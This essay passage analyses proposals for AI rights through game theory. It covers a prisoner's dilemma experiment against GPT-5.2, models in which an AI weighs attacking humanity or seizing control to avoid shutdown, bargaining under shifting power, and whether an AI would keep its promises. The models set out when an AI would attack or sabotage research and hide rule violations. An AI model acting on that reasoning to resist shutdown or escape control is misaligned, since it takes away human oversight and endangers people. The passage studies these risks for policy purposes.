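Salib and Goldstein's proposal also needs people to keep cooperating with a system they may not trust. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied a much milder case. They had 126 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a laboratory at Lancaster University. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. With these payoffs, grim trigger needs a continuation probability (δ) of only 0.35, so cooperation was easy to sustain in theory.

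The players knew that their opponent was an AI, and it started every game with no memory of earlier ones. Some players could chat with it before every round, and others only before the first round of each game. The researchers compared the results with those of 108 people who had played the same game with one another in an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative:

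| | Games 1–3 | Games 5–7 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI, chat before each game | 79.1 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| Two humans, chat before each game | 60.3 | 94.0 | 76.8 |
| Human and AI, chat before every round | 82.6 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Two humans, chat before every round | 73.6 | 98.8 | 87.2 |

People who played the AI cooperated around 80 per cent of the time throughout. Those who played one another cooperated less at first, but ended up cooperating almost all the time.

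People facing the AI also seem to have used harsher strategies than those facing another person. In the last three games with a chat only at the start, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 49 per cent of people facing the AI played grim trigger, while 55 per cent of those facing another person played tit for tat. When people could chat before every round, 71 per cent of those facing another person cooperated unconditionally, compared with 12 per cent of those facing the AI.

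Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people cooperated with the AI without coming to trust it the way they trusted other people. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the players' moves and messages rather than measuring trust directly. The players may also have cared less about the other side's payoff, since defecting against a program takes no money from anyone. The two groups also came from separate experiments with different amounts of time to chat, so something other than the opponent may explain part of the gap between them.

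The study is still mildly encouraging for the proposal, since people cooperated about four times out of five while relying largely on the threat of retaliation. But the stakes were low. Players earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up, and none faced an opponent that could end the game permanently and keep the winnings.

### How a longer future can lead to war

In Salib and Goldstein's model, victory brings a single payoff of 5,000, while each trade brings a new payoff, so enough trades are always worth more than an attack. But an AI that defeated humanity would also keep using what it had won.

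Suppose an AI earns r per period from trade. An attack costs it c once. With probability p it wins and gets g in every period from then on, and otherwise it gets nothing. Trade is then worth r/(1 − δ), and attacking is worth pg/(1 − δ) − c. Attacking is better if

p·g > r + c(1 − δ).

Let p be 0.25, g be 5, r be 1 and c be 10. When δ is 0.95, trade is worth 20 and attacking is worth 15, so the AI keeps the peace. When δ is 0.99, trade is worth 100 and attacking is worth 115, so it attacks. The AI switches from peace to attack when δ rises above 0.975.

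Patience can encourage an attack in this model, because the cost of war comes once and the prize lasts. It discourages defection under grim trigger, where a defector gains once and then loses in every later round. If p·g is less than r, the AI prefers trade however patient it is. If p·g is greater than r, a patient enough AI will attack however high the one-off cost, despite the prospect of more trades.

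Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000) that a longer future can make war more attractive. In their model, both sides keep paying for weapons to protect a settlement, while the winner of a war gains an advantage that lasts into later periods. The more the two sides care about those periods, the more tempting war becomes, even if settling would be better in the short run.

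Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. In his model, an AI earns 1 per period, but humans may shut it down at any time. It can remove this risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but carries a one-time loss. If δ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, staying under human control is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting the loss, so the AI seizes control if the loss is below about 49. With a δ of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it does so only if the loss is below about 3.7.

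Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, because people who foresaw this would try to shut it down first. But his model gives the AI every advantage. If a failed takeover could leave the AI with nothing, then with a δ of 0.99 it would need more than a 50 per cent chance of success to justify an attack, even if the attempt had no other downside. The model also leaves out trade. If working with people doubled the AI's income, staying at peace would be worth about 100.5 and the AI would have no reason to attack.

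In the same case, most of the AI's reason to attack comes from the risk of being shut down. If legal protection cut that risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per period, staying would be worth about 91, and the AI would attack only if the cost was below 8. So the model can also support giving AIs rights, provided the AIs believe humans will respect those rights.

### What happens when one side grows stronger

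Sometimes humans could keep the peace by offering the AI more. Suppose the two sides earn 5 per period between them, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. With a δ of 0.99 and a 25 per cent chance of winning, the AI will attack if it gets less than 1.15 per period. Humans would rather pay it anything up to 1.35 than fight. Raising the AI's payment from 1 to 1.2 would therefore keep the peace.

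This is Fearon's bargaining range again, and it narrows as patience increases. When δ falls to 0.95, the range is five times as wide, running from 0.75 to 1.75.

A deal is harder to reach if the AI is about to become stronger. Suppose everyone expects its chance of winning to rise to 50 per cent in the next period. From then on it will demand at least 2.4 per period, and it cannot bind itself in advance to accept less, so humans will get at most 2.6. Attacking now is worth 365 to the humans, compared with about 262 for waiting, even if they keep the whole 5 in the meantime.

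Powell showed that large, rapid shifts of power can cause war in this way even when both sides agree on the odds. The size of the shift the humans can tolerate depends on δ. In this example, when δ is 0.99, they attack if they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 25 per cent to above about 29 per cent in a single period. When δ is 0.95, that threshold is about 47 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein use the same reasoning, which they call the Thucydides trap, against rights that only protect AIs from harm. They say that rights to trade avoid the trap because both sides gain. I think that claim is too strong. Trade gives both sides more to lose, but it does not let the AI commit to how it will act once it is stronger, and the wealth it earns may make it stronger. Slow growth in the AI's power would be safer than a sudden jump, since humans could adjust the terms along the way.

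### Whether an AI would keep its promises

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a different bargain. People would let an AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and in return it would promise to devote a large share of the universe's resources to human wellbeing.

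According to the article, the AI would break the promise for two reasons. First, it probably would not see keeping its word as valuable in itself. Humans developed a sense of honour because our ancestors repeatedly dealt with the same people, and training an AI is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Second, nobody could punish a superintelligence, so keeping the promise would use up its resources and bring it nothing.

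Even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell whether it had. The article compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer should agree only if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. A clever seller who knows the buyer can't tell the difference will offer a broken one.

Machines that can read each other's code may do better. Researchers at MIRI, the institute behind the article, wrote a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But nobody can inspect an AI today and prove what it will do once it becomes superintelligent.

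This is a convincing objection to a bargain in which people hand over control first and rely on a promise afterwards. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which relies on the AI expecting to gain from further trade, not on its honour. But the proposal fails once the AI is strong enough. If an AI is certain to win and would lose almost nothing in a war, p is 1 and c is close to 0, so it attacks whenever g is greater than r. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain such a system. They disagree with If Anyone Builds It mainly about how useful peace with weaker systems would be.

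Much of the objection does not apply to Redwood's deals either. The article accepts that weaker AIs may keep agreements. Redwood's AI would do some of its work before getting paid, and people could check parts of that work right away, for example by testing a security hole the AI had reported. But they could not easily check whether it had kept a promise to stop sabotaging research, and its good conduct would not bind a more powerful successor.

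### Whether trade would stay worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein wrote their paper before the book came out, but part of it addresses the same worry, that an AI could use its rights to become strong enough to attack. They argue that trade with people could stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better than humans at every task.

The proposal gives the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, who is slower, $300 to do them. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so it could use its chips for something more valuable. The more it could achieve with each chip, the more it would gain by hiring people.

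Economists call this comparative advantage, and it has limits that the paper partly acknowledges. If the AI were short of energy instead of chips, people would be using up energy it needed, and it might do better to let them starve. The example also compares trading only with not trading. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, but she might gain more by seizing everything Betty owns.

The paper also suggests attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. An AI with property could lose it by breaking the rules, so it would have more reason to obey than one that expects to be shut down whatever it does. In the model above, these rules would keep p from rising, but only if people could detect violations by a system that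 might be good at hiding them.

Another suggestion is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, who can live without such chips. Under the model, the damage should be lasting. In the earlier example with a δ of 0.99, doubling the one-off cost of war from 10 to 20 would not stop the AI from attacking. Reducing the winner's income from 5 to 4 would stop it, because p·g would then equal r and no amount of patience could make war worthwhile. The AI would still have to believe that the system worked and that it could not disable the system first.

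Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights to a moderately powerful AI would at worst delay a war that would otherwise start at once. They admit the delay could harm humans if the AI used it to become unbeatable, but they think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. That conclusion depends heavily on their first table, in which war is certain without rights. If the situation were a Stag Hunt from the start, humans and AIs might keep the peace without AI rights, and letting the AI grow rich would be harder to justify.
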